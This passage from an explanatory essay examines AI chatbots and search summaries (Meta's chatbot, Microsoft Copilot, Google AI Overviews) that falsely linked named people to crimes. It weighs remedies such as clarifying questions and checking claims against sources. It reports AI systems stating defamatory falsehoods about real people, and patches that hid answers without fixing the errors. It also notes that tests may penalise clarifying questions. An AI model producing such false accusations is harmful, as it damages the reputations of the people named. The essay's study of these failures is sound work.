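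Meta tried something similar for Robby Starbuck. According to his lawsuit, as reported by The Daily Signal, he complained to Meta's executives and lawyers in 2024, and months later the company removed his name from its chatbot's written replies. In April 2025 he learned that the chatbot's voice feature was still producing the false claim that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". The written and spoken replies may have come from slightly different systems, but Meta seems to have removed his name from the written replies without correcting the false link between him and the riot.

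AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes* records that Microsoft's attempts to remove the claims about Bernklau also worked only temporarily. Microsoft hasn't explained what it changed. If it suppressed particular answers, Copilot could still find his articles on the web and misread them again.

### Asking who is meant, and checking the answer

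A chatbot that has information on two people called Maren Oldacre could ask which one the employer means. Answering takes the user a few seconds, and the question directly addresses the risk of mixing the two people up. But developers have a reason not to encourage such questions, because tests may count them as failures, as happened with GPT-3.5. Asking also can't help when the chatbot has found only one of the two.

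Google's AI Overviews have drawn such distinctions unprompted. In the publishers' case over the Verlagshaus24 shop, Munich Regional Court I (2026) records that after their complaint, searches for the shop and the German word for "scam" produced new overviews warning readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Yet a search on 10 February, eight days after the complaint, produced a text much like the original ones. Google argued that the disputed text had disappeared through machine learning and that there was no danger of a repeat, but the court granted the injunction. Since the overviews had already varied from one search to the next, the better answers may be due as much to chance as to any correction.

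The judges suggested a firmer remedy, which is to compare each overview with the pages it draws on. They wrote that Google could do this without contacting the owners of those pages, and that it had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other company, so a system that required a supporting passage for every claim would have had to delete the claim that they were connected. The same rule should catch an invented story like the one about Holmen, but only if the system runs a search.

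Checking whether a source supports a claim would not have caught the summary about Jeffery Battle, because a genuine page supports the terrorism conviction. The system would also have to check whether the page is about the aerospace educator, as D-FActScore does. Even this isn't enough for Bernklau, because he wrote the articles, and they contain his name and describe the crimes. The checker has to recognise that he is the writer and not the abuser. If the checker is itself a language model, it may misread the article just as Copilot seems to have done.

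Models mix people up less often when they have accurate descriptions of them, but a search tool has to find those descriptions first. Nobody seems to have measured how many false accusations a commercial search tool would avoid by checking claims against sources, or how many true statements it would delete.

Such a check could even work against the man whose fraud conviction an appeal court overturned. Hundreds of genuine articles support the claim that he was convicted, so a system that stops at the first supporting passage will approve it. To protect him, the system would have to keep searching for a later article that contradicts the claim.
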